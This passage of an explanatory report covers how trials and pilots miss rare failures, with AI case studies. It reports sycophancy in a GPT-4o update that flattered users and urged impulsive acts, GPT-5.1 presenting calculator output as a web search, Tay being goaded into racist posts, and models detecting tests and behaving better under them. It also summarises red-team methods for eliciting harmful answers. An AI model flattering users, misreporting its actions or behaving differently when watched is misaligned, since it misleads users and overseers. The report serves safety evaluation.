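Allcott also tested how well smaller samples of sites would have predicted the average of all 111. Randomly drawn sites gave much better predictions than the same number of sites taken in the order they joined, which remained misleading until nearly all the sites were included. If a random draw is impossible, Allcott suggests making a special effort to recruit reluctant partners. Researchers who can choose only a few sites can also pick them for what they would reveal about other places. *Selecting Experimental Sites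 for External Validity*, by Gechter, Hirano and colleagues, provides a method for this.

Every Opower site saved some electricity, so these trials show a benefit shrinking but reveal little about harm. Carotid endarterectomy, an operation on the artery in the neck meant to prevent strokes, is a better example for safety. One large trial, the Asymptomatic Carotid Artery Study, accepted only surgeons with excellent safety records. It rejected 40% of applicants and later barred surgeons whose patients had done badly. Vaganay (2016), in *Cluster Sampling Bias in Government-Sponsored Evaluations*, cites a review of 46 sets of operations that surgeons published in the five years after the trial. The death rate from surgery was eight times as high as in the trial, and the risk of stroke and death was about three times as high.

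Some of that difference may come from the patients rather than the surgeons. But Allcott reports that use of the operation nearly doubled after two large trials in the 1990s, although death rates were significantly higher at hospitals outside the trials. Drugs might have been better for some patients at those hospitals. The main danger was an operation by a less practised surgeon, and the trial's entry rules had kept such surgeons out.

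### Unrepresentative sites without a flattering result

Site selection doesn't always distort the result. Wang and Yang contrast their findings with those of Gechter and Meager, who in 2021 found limited bias from the choice of sites in experiments on cash transfers and microcredit. Two research networks, the Jameel Poverty Action Lab and Innovations for Poverty Action, initiated these experiments.

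Allcott compared 1,903 microcredit lenders around the world, of which about 2% had worked with academics on randomised trials. These partners differed from the rest on six of eight characteristics. For example, they were older and larger, and had fewer staff per borrower. This result and the finding above can both be true because, under the selection formula, unusual sites bias a trial only if whatever makes them unusual also changes the effect.

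Vaganay examined 68 evaluations of British employment and welfare pilots from 1997 to 2010 to see whether officials had chosen sites likely to produce good results. The chosen districts were unrepresentative, but not in ways likely to boost the results. This was so even though the officials who chose them were mainly responsible for carrying out the reforms and often invited the managers of local job centres to bid for a pilot. Officials consistently favoured some districts, including those with more clients than average. That could even be an advantage for a safety trial, since a busy office is a good place to find out how well a new procedure works under pressure.

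The American states also differ from China. *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (DellaVigna and Kim, 2025) traced 602 state policies over seven decades and found that states with more capable governments were no more likely to introduce new policies. Since 1990, however, a state's politics have predicted whether it introduces partisan laws. The study does not show whether a law that worked in one state worked equally well in the next.

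Organisers need to check for the risk that trial sites are unrepresentative, and they seldom design trials to avoid it. Vaganay cites a review of 273 randomised social experiments, only seven of which were designed to represent the population of interest.

### Extra effort, a new operator and full participation

In the selection formula, each county has one fixed effect. But organisers can change that effect by putting more effort into the trial than the full programme will receive, as Chinese counties did with their extra spending. Suppose that, in the example of the 100 counties, extra staff add one point wherever the trial takes place. The trial result is then 4.8. Choosing sites at random does not solve this problem, because even a perfectly representative set of counties would give 1.2, six times the true figure.

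Extra staff are hard to avoid when the system on trial might be dangerous. The developer's on-site engineers and a supervisor who reads every complaint protect the people in the trial, and it would be reckless to remove them on the first day. But their work can also mask failures that would appear without them, so the organiser can record the problems they catch and withdraw them from some sites before deciding whether to expand the programme.

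A different organisation may also run the expanded programme. Charities and universities run many successful trials in poor countries, and governments then take over. *Experimental evidence on scaling up education reforms in Kenya* (Bold, Kimenyi and colleagues, 2018) describes an experiment that tested what difference this makes in Kenya, where the government planned to hire extra teachers on short contracts. The experiment covered 192 state primary schools across all eight provinces. The researchers randomly assigned 64 schools to get no contract teacher, 64 to get one through the Ministry of Education and 64 to get one on the same contract through the charity World Vision.

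Test scores rose by 0.18 standard deviations in the charity's schools, but the researchers could not distinguish the effect in the ministry's schools from zero. Schools were assigned to the two organisations at random, so richer or better sites cannot explain the gap, and differences between the teachers explained little of it. The ministry made fewer monitoring visits and paid its teachers later, and late pay was associated with smaller gains in learning.

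Politics also seems to have mattered. In October 2010, four months after the pilot began and a year before it ended, the ministry hired 18,000 contract teachers across the country. The national teachers' union opposed the plan and demanded permanent jobs and union wages for all of them. Bold and colleagues find what they call tentative evidence that the dispute made teachers in the ministry's schools doubt that their jobs depended on performance, even though the union's agreements did not formally cover them. They saw no such effect in the charity's schools. The programme's size probably caused this problem, since a few dozen contract teachers would be unlikely to provoke a national union.

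The same thing can happen without politics. A training course may help the first hundred people who take it to get jobs, partly at the expense of those who did not, but that advantage disappears when everyone has the certificate. Andrews and Oster warn that their method cannot predict such changes, which need a separate estimate. No choice of sites can reveal them if each site is small compared with the surrounding market or system.

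One version of Kenya's experiment worked under both operators. Teachers raised scores by 0.4 standard deviations when they received the higher salary and a parents' committee had been trained to oversee them, although few schools tried this combination. The ministry hired the 18,000 teachers before the pilot's results were available, and it did not adopt the features that had worked best. The trial therefore met the exposure condition but not the timing or change conditions, much like the English social care pilot.

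Programmes started by charities can still succeed after governments take them over. Bold and colleagues give large deworming campaigns as an example, and suggest that results are most likely to weaken when a programme is politically sensitive or needs a lot of support from officials.

### Academic trials and government trials

Comparing published trials with large-scale ones can exaggerate how much a programme's effect weakens as it grows. A nudge is a small change in how a choice or message is presented, such as a reworded reminder to apply for a benefit, and several governments have set up "nudge units" to test such changes. *RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) compared trials in academic journals with 126 government trials covering 23 million people, including every trial run by two of the largest American units. The average nudge raised take-up by 8.7 percentage points (33.4%)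 in the journal trials and by 1.4 points (8.0%) in the government trials.

Wang and Yang cite this as a case of effects shrinking at scale. However, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, which small sample sizes made worse. Small trials produce erratic results, and those showing large effects are more likely to be published. Most of the remaining gap came from differences in the kinds of nudge the two groups tested. This evidence suggests that the typical nudge was already weaker than journal results implied, rather than losing five-sixths of its effect when the government adopted it.

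Similar selection could skew the evidence on safety. If firms publicise trials that went well and say little about the others, a regulator who reads the published record will underestimate how often products fail, even if the firms report every published trial honestly.

### When a favourable sample is informative

Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) proved in *Strategic sample selection* that hand-picked results are not always worth less to a decision-maker than random ones. They compared the highest results from a larger batch with the same number of random results.

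If a firm tries a device at ten clinics where it works equally well, the results differ only by chance. If this noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and the firm reports the best result, that result will be on average 1.54 above the true value. A regulator who knows that there were ten clinics can subtract 1.54. The corrected figure has a standard deviation of about 0.59, compared with 1 for a single result picked at random, so it is the more accurate estimate.

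This works because very high values are so rare under a bell curve that the best of ten nearly always falls within a narrow range. If the noise has thick tails, meaning extreme results are fairly common, the best of ten may well be one of them. In an earlier draft, Di Tillio and colleagues show that selection can then harm the evaluator.

Whether selection helps or hurts depends on the reverse hazard rate, which is the probability density at a given result divided by the probability of a result no higher than that. When a result is the truth plus noise, selection helps if the logarithm of this rate is concave (bends downwards) and hurts if it is convex (bends upwards). Selection helps when the noise is normal. With the Gumbel distribution, which statisticians use for extremes such as floods, the logarithm is a straight line, so picking the best of ten shifts the result without changing its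 precision.

The main result also applies to selection that the evaluator anticipates, but few regulators know how many sites a firm considered before choosing the good ones. Wang and Yang's evidence suggests that Beijing did not fully discount the results of its own trials for selection. The example also assumes the same true effect at every site. Where the effects differ, as in the 100 counties, results from the best site reveal little about the worst.

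The theorem can still help regulators interpret trial results. In its account of the same work, the University of Copenhagen asks whether an examiner should pick the questions or let the candidate choose them from a longer list. A candidate who fails on questions they chose themselves has almost certainly not learned the subject. By the same reasoning, a regulator should take a failure at a strong, well-staffed site very seriously, because weaker sites will probably have the same problem, but a success there is much less reassuring.

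### Which sites reveal failures in medical AI?

Two well-known cases from medicine show how much the site matters. Both systems are now several years old, so their error rates don't describe current ones.

In 2018 and 2019, Google tried a system in Thailand that checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, which can blind people with diabetes. In laboratory tests it had been about as accurate as a specialist. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed its use in eleven clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses often had to take the photographs in rooms they could not darken, and slow internet connections held up the queue. The system rejected 21% of the 1,838 images from the first six months as too poor to grade.

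Under the original rules, patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long journey for someone with healthy eyes. The researchers changed the rules so that a specialist would first look at the image and the patient's records. This trial meets all four conditions for a safety lesson, though the harm was modest. It revealed the problem because it took place in ordinary clinics. In an eye hospital with a dark room and a trained photographer, the images would have been good and the researchers would have missed the problem.

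Epic, an American company that sells electronic patient records, used data from three health systems to develop a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model was supposed to warn staff early. Hundreds of hospitals already had it when Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* in 2021. They tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays and measured its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who does not. Random guessing would score 0.5. Epic's own figures ranged from 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, yet it would have raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

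Epic objected that hospitals are supposed to tune the model before using it. The company later revised the model and, as the news site STAT reported in 2022, began recommending that hospitals train it on their own data first. The discovery led to these changes only long after the model was in wide use.

Testing a model at one hospital does not show how well it will work at others. In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues compared the Epic sepsis model's performance at nine hospitals in a single network. It did worse where sepsis was more common and where patients had more other illnesses. A trial run only at the hospitals with healthier patients would have missed the model's weaker performance at those with the most sepsis.

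Hospitals can look for such failures without putting patients at risk by running a silent trial, in which the system processes current patients' data but clinicians do not see its output. The Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto did this with a model that predicts which infants with swollen kidneys have an obstruction. *The silent trial* (Kwong et al., 2022) reports that the model's AUC fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in the silent trial, no better than chance. The team traced the fall to changes in the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format. They corrected for these changes before any doctor relied on the model, and the AUC returned to between 0.85 and 0.91.

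A silent trial reveals only problems in producing predictions from patient data. Because nobody acts on the predictions, it cannot show whether nurses will start ignoring alarms after many false ones, or whether doctors will trust a wrong prediction.

Testing also has to take place where the system will be used, and many hospitals do no local checks. Paige Nong and colleagues, in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), analysed a national survey from 2023. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of these, 61% had tested their models' accuracy on their own patients' data and 44% had tested them for bias. Hospitals were more likely to have run these tests if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger health system or built their own models. A poor independent hospital that buys its model from a supplier probably differs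 most from the places where the developers tested it, and is also among the least likely to check.

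## How rare a failure can a small trial detect?

Even a trial at an ordinary, busy hospital can miss a failure if it includes too few patients. The trial needs more patients to detect a rarer failure.

### The detection formula

Suppose a system fails in a share *p* of cases, and each case is independent of the others. It handles one case correctly with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* cases in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the trial shows at least one failure is therefore:

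1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to a trial of 250 cases, the threshold Utah set for reviewed renewals in its trial of AI prescription renewals.

| How often the failure strikes | Chance of seeing it in 250 cases | Cases needed for a 95% chance | Failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in 100 | 92% | about 300 | 10,000 |
| Once in 1,000 | 22% | about 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Once in 10,000 | 2.5% | about 30,000 | 100 |

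A trial of this size is good at finding common failures, but it would almost certainly miss one that occurs once in 10,000 uses. In a service with a million uses a year, that failure would happen about 100 times a year.

The same formula shows which failure rates a trial without failures can rule out. A trial of *n* cases has a 5% chance of finding no failures when the failure rate *p* satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996, and for small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* cases without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. For 250 cases without a failure, the limit is 1.2%, or 12,000 failures in a million uses.

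*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. The rule works well for samples of more than about 30.

The rule gives an upper limit, which is easy to mistake for an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits out of caution can backfire when later decisions rely on them. Suppose a hospital knows that its old system fails once in 200 cases, and a replacement has handled 250 cases without a failure. If managers treat the upper limit of 1.2% as the replacement's failure rate, they will keep the old system, although the new one may well be safer.

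The paper recommends starting from what people already know. If experience with similar tools is equivalent to seeing about one failure in 2,000 cases, another 250 cases without a failure lower the estimated rate only to one in 2,250. A small trial with no failures should therefore change people's estimates of rare failures very little.

### Why real trials detect less

The formula assumes independent cases, but the cases in a trial are often alike. Suppose that 25 patients each use a system ten times, and that the failure affects one patient in 1,000 but happens every time that patient uses the system. The trial then has 25 independent cases rather than 250, and its chance of showing the failure falls from 22% to 2.5%. People whom the organisers exclude add no cases to the trial.

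Reviewers also overlook failures. If they notice only a share *d* of them, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ and the upper limit rises to 3/(*dn*). If reviewers catch half the failures, finding none in 250 cases is compatible with a failure rate as high as 2.4%. When researchers report that a drug had no serious side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly they looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

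OpenAI faced both problems when it looked for misbehaviour in ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had a newer model write another. This let them count misbehaviour before release and compare it with what happened afterwards. They left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, so the results apply best to other conversations.

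For one model, GPT-5.4, the team also audited about 700,000 real replies after release for new kinds of misbehaviour. The rule of three, which assumes that the audit would notice even a single instance, would put the threshold at about one in 230,000. The researchers assumed only that the audit would find any new type that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten such types. This raised the threshold to about one in 35,000, nearly seven times as high, and the result still depends on their assumption about what the audit would find.

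Software updates during a trial make rare failures harder to detect. If a developer updates a system after 200 of 250 cases, only the last 50 test the new version. Even if none of those 50 fails, they show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The earlier cases keep some value because most updates change little, but an update can introduce a failure that no earlier version had. GPT-5.1, for example, began using its web browser as a calculator while presenting the result as a search.

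The conditions of a trial can differ from real use even when the model is the same. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would misuse the browser in this way 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but the real figure was 35.2. They attribute this error, their worst, mainly to differences between the simulation and the live service. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold, but says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

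### Failures that appear only at scale

Even a trial of 30,000 cases would miss some failures, because they arise only when a system is in wide use or has been running for a long time.

Copies of the same software can all fail at once, so rides in a fleet that shares software are not independent cases. On 31 March 2026, at least 100 driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on the roads of Wuhan, China, Reuters (2026) reported. Police suspected a system failure and said that nobody was hurt, according to Caixin Global (2026). If a shared fault occurs once a year on average, a three-month trial has about a 22% chance of including it, whether the trial uses five cars or 500. The fault would also look minor in a trial with only five cars.

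Many copies of a system can also overwhelm a resource they share. In December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited in the road and added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller outages.

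An invented example shows why a small trial would miss this. Ten cars share one remote assistant, who can answer 30 requests an hour. In a blackout each car sends two requests an hour, and the assistant can handle all 20. The company then grows to 1,000 cars. Requests are rare on a normal day, so it employs only 20 assistants, who can answer 600 an hour. In the next blackout the cars send 2,000 requests an hour, and the queue grows by 1,400 every hour.

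Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the taxis stranded in the San Francisco blackout were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. That is hard to do if remote assistance treats each car separately. A fleet of five cars has only 10 pairs that could block each other, compared with 124,750 in a fleet of 500, and a small fleet spread over a city may never have two cars stuck at the same junction.

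Attackers may ignore a system until it offers them money or an audience. In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. The company had tested it with groups of users and prepared for many kinds of abuse. Within a day of its public launch, an organised group had led it to post racist messages, and Microsoft took it offline. The earlier testers had no comparable audience, and adding more well-meaning testers would not have given a fair estimate of how often the public would attack it.

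People also stop checking a system that seems to work. In March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the employee supposed to be watching the road was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber for doing too little to counter complacency about automation. The crash happened during testing, so a trial can expose complacency, but only if it lasts long enough for people to relax. If reviewers catch 95% of a system's errors in the first month and 60% a year later, eight times as many errors reach users, even though the software is no worse.

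### Provoking rare failures

Developers can try to provoke a rare failure instead of waiting for it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small language models. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the five, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each once, and at least one harmful answer to 74% when it answered each 10,000 times. Newer models may behave differently, but the experiment shows that testing each request only once can miss many failures.

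Sampling 10,000 answers per question takes a lot of computation, so the team also used a method called importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activity to make it more likely to give harmful answers, then sampled from the altered model. They weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to produce it compared with the altered one. For example, if the altered model gives harmful answers one time in ten, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give those same answers, the original's rate is one in 10,000. The estimates matched those from repeated sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

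A newer method, described in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026), can estimate the rates of rarer failures, down to about one in 100,000. It uses up to about 1,000 labelled answers and a scan of unlabelled ones. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate.

Importance sampling can give erratic estimates if the unsafe version rarely fails in the way the original does, because a few answers then get enormous weights (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). The estimates also apply only to particular requests, and Angell and colleagues found that a harmless rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

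Stress tests are generally better at showing that a failure is possible than how often it will happen. They may turn up failures too rare to matter and miss others because the testers looked in the wrong place. AI models can also often distinguish tests from real use, and may behave better when tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to make this distinction, it correctly labelled at least 98.9% of conventional tests and mislabelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests.

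### Forecasting from a small sample

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic developed a way to forecast failures that a small sample does not contain. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, such as 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making chlorine gas.
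2. Estimate each query's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that the model refused once may still have a *p* of one in 10,000.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). Plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points and extend it to rarer queries. The line should be straight if the highest scores follow the Gumbel distribution.

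As a simplified example, suppose the worst query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁴ and the worst in 1,000 has one of 10⁻³. The exponent has shrunk by a quarter, from 4 to 3, and on a straight line it shrinks by another quarter with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast exponent is therefore 2.25 for the worst query in 10,000, a probability of about one in 180, and about 1.7 for the worst in 100,000, or about one in 50. The developer can expect a query that bad even though nobody has seen one yet.

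The team tested the method by forecasting the worst of up to 90,000 queries from much smaller samples. With a sample of 900 and a target of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. Across all the misuse settings for this forecast, including some with samples of only 100, the share was 72%. The average error on a logarithmic scale corresponds to a factor of about 50, so some misses were very large. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

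An estimate within a factor of ten is crude, but it is far more informative than a trial with no failures, which leaves the risk of a rare one almost unknown. But the developer has to know which behaviour to look for, and later queries must resemble the sample. The experiments did not include attackers who change their approach after a failed attempt. Most also measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is easier to compute than the probability of any useful instructions.

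The method suits software that can answer the same question many times. A health service could replay a recorded call to an automated telephone line hundreds of times, but it could not rerun the patient's actions after the call.

### Stopping rules

When a trial reveals a failure, people with a stake in the launch can argue that it was a fluke, as the board of the hypothetical telephone line did with its eleven calls. A stopping rule guards against this by setting in advance how many failures, and how serious, will halt the trial.

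Choosing how many failures should stop a trial involves a trade-off. In a trial of 250 cases, stopping at the first failure would halt 92% of products that fail once in 100 cases, but also 22% of those that fail once in 1,000, which may be good enough to keep. Waiting for a second failure would reduce the 22% to about 3%, but it would also reduce the 92% to 71%. Neither rule helps much with a failure that occurs once in 10,000 cases, because it probably won't occur during the trial.

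The rule also has to cover what happens after a halt. Suppose the developer changes the product after each failure and starts a new count of 250, but the changes do not work. A product that fails once in 100 cases has an 8% chance of getting through 250 cases without a failure, so it would pass after about a dozen attempts on average. The organisers should report every attempt, because a regulator who saw only the last one would think the product much safer than it is.

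OpenAI's audit of GPT-5.4 shows that an AI developer can commit in advance to a threshold for new misbehaviour. The researchers registered theirs before they looked at the results, and they disclosed later changes to their forecasts and analysis. But the threshold determined only what they could conclude, and did not oblige OpenAI to withdraw the model if they found new misbehaviour.

### Expanding in steps

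Each expansion can serve as the trial for the next if it is small enough. After *n* cases without a failure, the failure rate could be as high as 3/*n*, so the next *m* cases could be expected to contain up to about 3*m*/*n* failures. If the organisers double the total each time, *m* equals *n*, and each expansion could be expected to contain up to about three failures. If they add ten times as many cases as they have already seen, that number rises to about 30. Starting from 250 cases, twelve doublings bring the total to just over a million.

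The organisers need to recalculate after every step. A single failure in *n* cases raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/*n* to 4.7/*n*, so they need to make the next step smaller or fix the fault. If a failure kills people, three failures may be far too many, and doubling is too fast unless other evidence shows that the system is safe. Jones and colleagues similarly suggest updating their forecasts during deployment to estimate how much longer a model can run at low risk.

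The calculation assumes that the next cases will be like the earlier ones, but expansion usually brings new users and places, so failure-free cases in one city should count as weaker evidence of safety in the next. By August 2026, Waymo had expanded to 15 American cities, and its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

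Expanding in small steps also gives little protection against failures that start suddenly when a shared resource runs out. Waymo's confirmation checks had worked during smaller outages, so a calculation based on those would have been reassuring. Before each step, the organisers can list the resources that all the copies depend on, such as remote staff or a mobile network, and test whether these could support the larger number of copies. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had called for emergency planning of this kind, covering lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and roads blocked by the vehicles themselves.

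## Do trials measure what would reveal failure?

A trial can be large enough for a failure to occur and still miss it if nobody measures anything the failure would change. Organisers who gain from approval have a reason to choose measures that a failure would not change, and they can do so without falsifying any results.

### Designing a test to win approval

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this incentive in 2011, using a model known as Bayesian persuasion. Their example was a prosecutor who decides how to investigate a defendant but must report the findings truthfully to a judge. The same model applies to a developer and a regulator.

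Suppose 30 in every 100 AI systems are safe, and the regulator approves a system if it is at least 50% likely to be safe. Without a test, the regulator approves nothing, because each system has only a 30% chance of being safe. A perfect test would let it approve the 30 safe ones.

The developer can win more approvals with a weaker test that passes all 30 safe systems and 30 of the 70 unsafe ones. A system that passes is exactly 50% likely to be safe, so the regulator approves all 60. That is twice as many as with a perfect test, but half of them are unsafe.

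More generally, let *p* be the share of systems that are safe and *t* the probability of safety that the regulator demands. The developer wants to pass the largest share *x* of unsafe systems that still satisfies the regulator:

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*) = *t*

This gives *x* = *p*(1 − *t*) / ((1 − *p*)*t*), and the regulator approves a share *p*/*t* of all systems. A stricter regulator forces the developer to run a better test. If the regulator requires a 90% probability that a system is safe, instead of 50%, the test can pass only one in 21 unsafe systems. Approvals then fall from 60% to 33%, and a tenth of the approved systems are unsafe.

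The regulator in this model gains nothing from the test, even though it understands the test perfectly. A 50% threshold makes sense if an unsafe system does as much harm as a safe one does good. The harm from the 30 unsafe systems then cancels the benefit of the 30 safe ones, so the public is no better off than if the regulator had rejected all 100.

The model assumes that the developer and the regulator start with the same estimate of 30%, and that the developer chooses the test before learning whether its system is safe. It also assumes that the regulator knows how lenient the test is and sees the true result, and that the developer can build any test at no cost and cares only about approval.

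Some of these assumptions are too optimistic about developers. A real firm may know about a weakness and steer the trial away from it, and a real regulator may not realise how lenient the test was. Other assumptions are too pessimistic, since most firms also want to avoid lawsuits and many engineers want to find faults. Also, nobody can tune a test to pass exactly three in seven unsafe systems. The 60% figure therefore illustrates the incentive and is not a forecast of how many approved products are dangerous.

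### Adding a second test

Suppose the regulator adds its own test. Every safe system passes it, and it catches half of the unsafe ones, including half of those that passed the developer's test. Of the 60 systems that reach it, 30 are safe and 30 are unsafe. All the safe systems and 15 of the unsafe ones pass, so a third of the approved systems are unsafe instead of half.

A developer who knows about the second test in advance can undo this improvement by making the first test easier. If six in seven unsafe systems pass the first test, 60 reach the regulator, which catches 30. The regulator again approves 60 systems, half of them unsafe.

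| Tests | Approved, out of 100 | Unsafe among those approved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A perfect test | 30 | 0 |
| The developer's test | 60 | 30 |
| The developer's test, then a surprise test that catches half of unsafe systems | 45 | 15 |
| The same two tests, with the second announced in advance | 60 | 30 |
| An announced second test that catches 90% of unsafe systems | 37 | 7 |

An announced second test makes approvals safer only if it catches more than four in seven unsafe systems by itself. A regulator with a weaker test can still benefit from it by choosing the test's details after the developer has settled its own.

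A second test has to measure something different from the first, even if a different organisation runs it. If a developer tests an automated symptom line only on callers who describe their pain in textbook terms, and the regulator then does the same, a system that fails with other callers will pass both tests.

### Which measures would a serious failure change?

Organisers choose what to count in a trial but rarely choose a pass rate. One way to check a trial's plan is to imagine that a serious failure has happened and ask which planned figures would be different.

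| Measure | Would a serious failure change it? |
|---|---|
| Number of users | Rarely, unless the failure becomes public or drives people away |
| Satisfaction | Only if users notice the harm, and it can rise if the harmful behaviour is pleasant |
| Speed | Usually not, and skipping a safety check makes a system faster |
| Funds raised | Not until investors hear of the failure |
| Agreement with experts | Yes if the failure is common, but a rare one barely moves the average |
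| Complaints | Only if the victim notices the harm, blames the system and bothers to complain |
| Injuries | Yes, but only after someone is hurt, and only if somebody traces the injury to the system |
| Near misses | Yes, and before anyone is hurt, if somebody looks for them and writes them down |

Trials rely heavily on the first four measures partly because firms already collect them to run the business. An organiser can therefore unintentionally end up with measures that rarely reveal failure.

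Agreement with experts is harder to judge. Suppose an AI system agrees with doctors in 990 of 1,000 cases. The agreement rate is 99% whether the ten disagreements are all harmless differences of opinion or one involves a fatal error. The system and the doctors can also make the same mistake, which would count as agreement. Someone has to read the disagreements and check some of the agreements against what later happened to the patients.

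Near misses are the most useful measure for a small trial because they are more common than injuries. They are also the easiest to undercount by defining them narrowly. When a test driver takes over from a self-driving car, for instance, someone has to decide whether the car would have crashed.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, after a small trial in which users seemed to like it. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

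OpenAI had run offline tests, which use prepared sets of questions, on mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests focused mostly on harm that a malicious user could do and on the model's answers about high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing the results with the existing version's. It recorded thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people preferred, and how they used the product.

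The offline results generally looked good, and so did the A/B test. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and researchers at the company were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model. Some of them said this one felt slightly off. They did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The update had good figures, and the company released it despite these impressions because the trial users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

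A larger A/B test would not have helped. Testing a million users instead of a few thousand would have shown OpenAI more precisely that people liked the new version, and their liking it was part of the problem. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first and shorter account, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Someone who gives a thumbs-up when told to leave their job tonight may feel differently six months later.

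The ratings were also a poor independent check because OpenAI had used the same kind of feedback to train the update. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will tend to earn them in a trial, whether or not its advice is good.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

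The small trial produced a vague warning, which did not prevent the full release. The failure became clear after the update was released. OpenAI reacted within days, but the update had already reached all of ChatGPT.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release. It also planned an extra stage for volunteers to try some models early and comment on them. Most importantly, it committed to blocking releases based on expert judgement even when the A/B results look good. This matters because a sycophancy test catches a failure OpenAI already knows about, and the first sign of the next unfamiliar one may again be a tester's unease.

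### Utah counts complaints about legal services

In August 2020, the Utah Supreme Court opened a sandbox for legal services, which is separate from the state's trial of AI prescription renewals. The legal sandbox admitted providers that the normal rules would bar, such as firms owned by non-lawyers. Nabil (2024) calls it the most notable sandbox in the United States in *Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Sandboxes*.

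Utah's sandbox office compared the number of complaints of harm with the number of services delivered, a measure that a serious failure could change. Clients can report three kinds of harm on the Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form*: getting a wrong or inappropriate legal result, failing to use their legal rights because of ignorance or bad advice, and buying an unnecessary or inappropriate service.

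*An Interim Evaluation of Utah's Legal Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornett, Bednarz and Teufel, 2025) reports that by January 2024 providers had delivered 76,216 services and the office had received 14 complaints. Nine of the complaints concerned one of the three harms, or one for every 8,468 services. Three audits of providers found no substantial harm. The evaluators work for IAALS, a research institute at the University of Denver that had published the model on which Utah largely based the sandbox. They therefore had some stake in its success, though they call the data on quality extremely limited.

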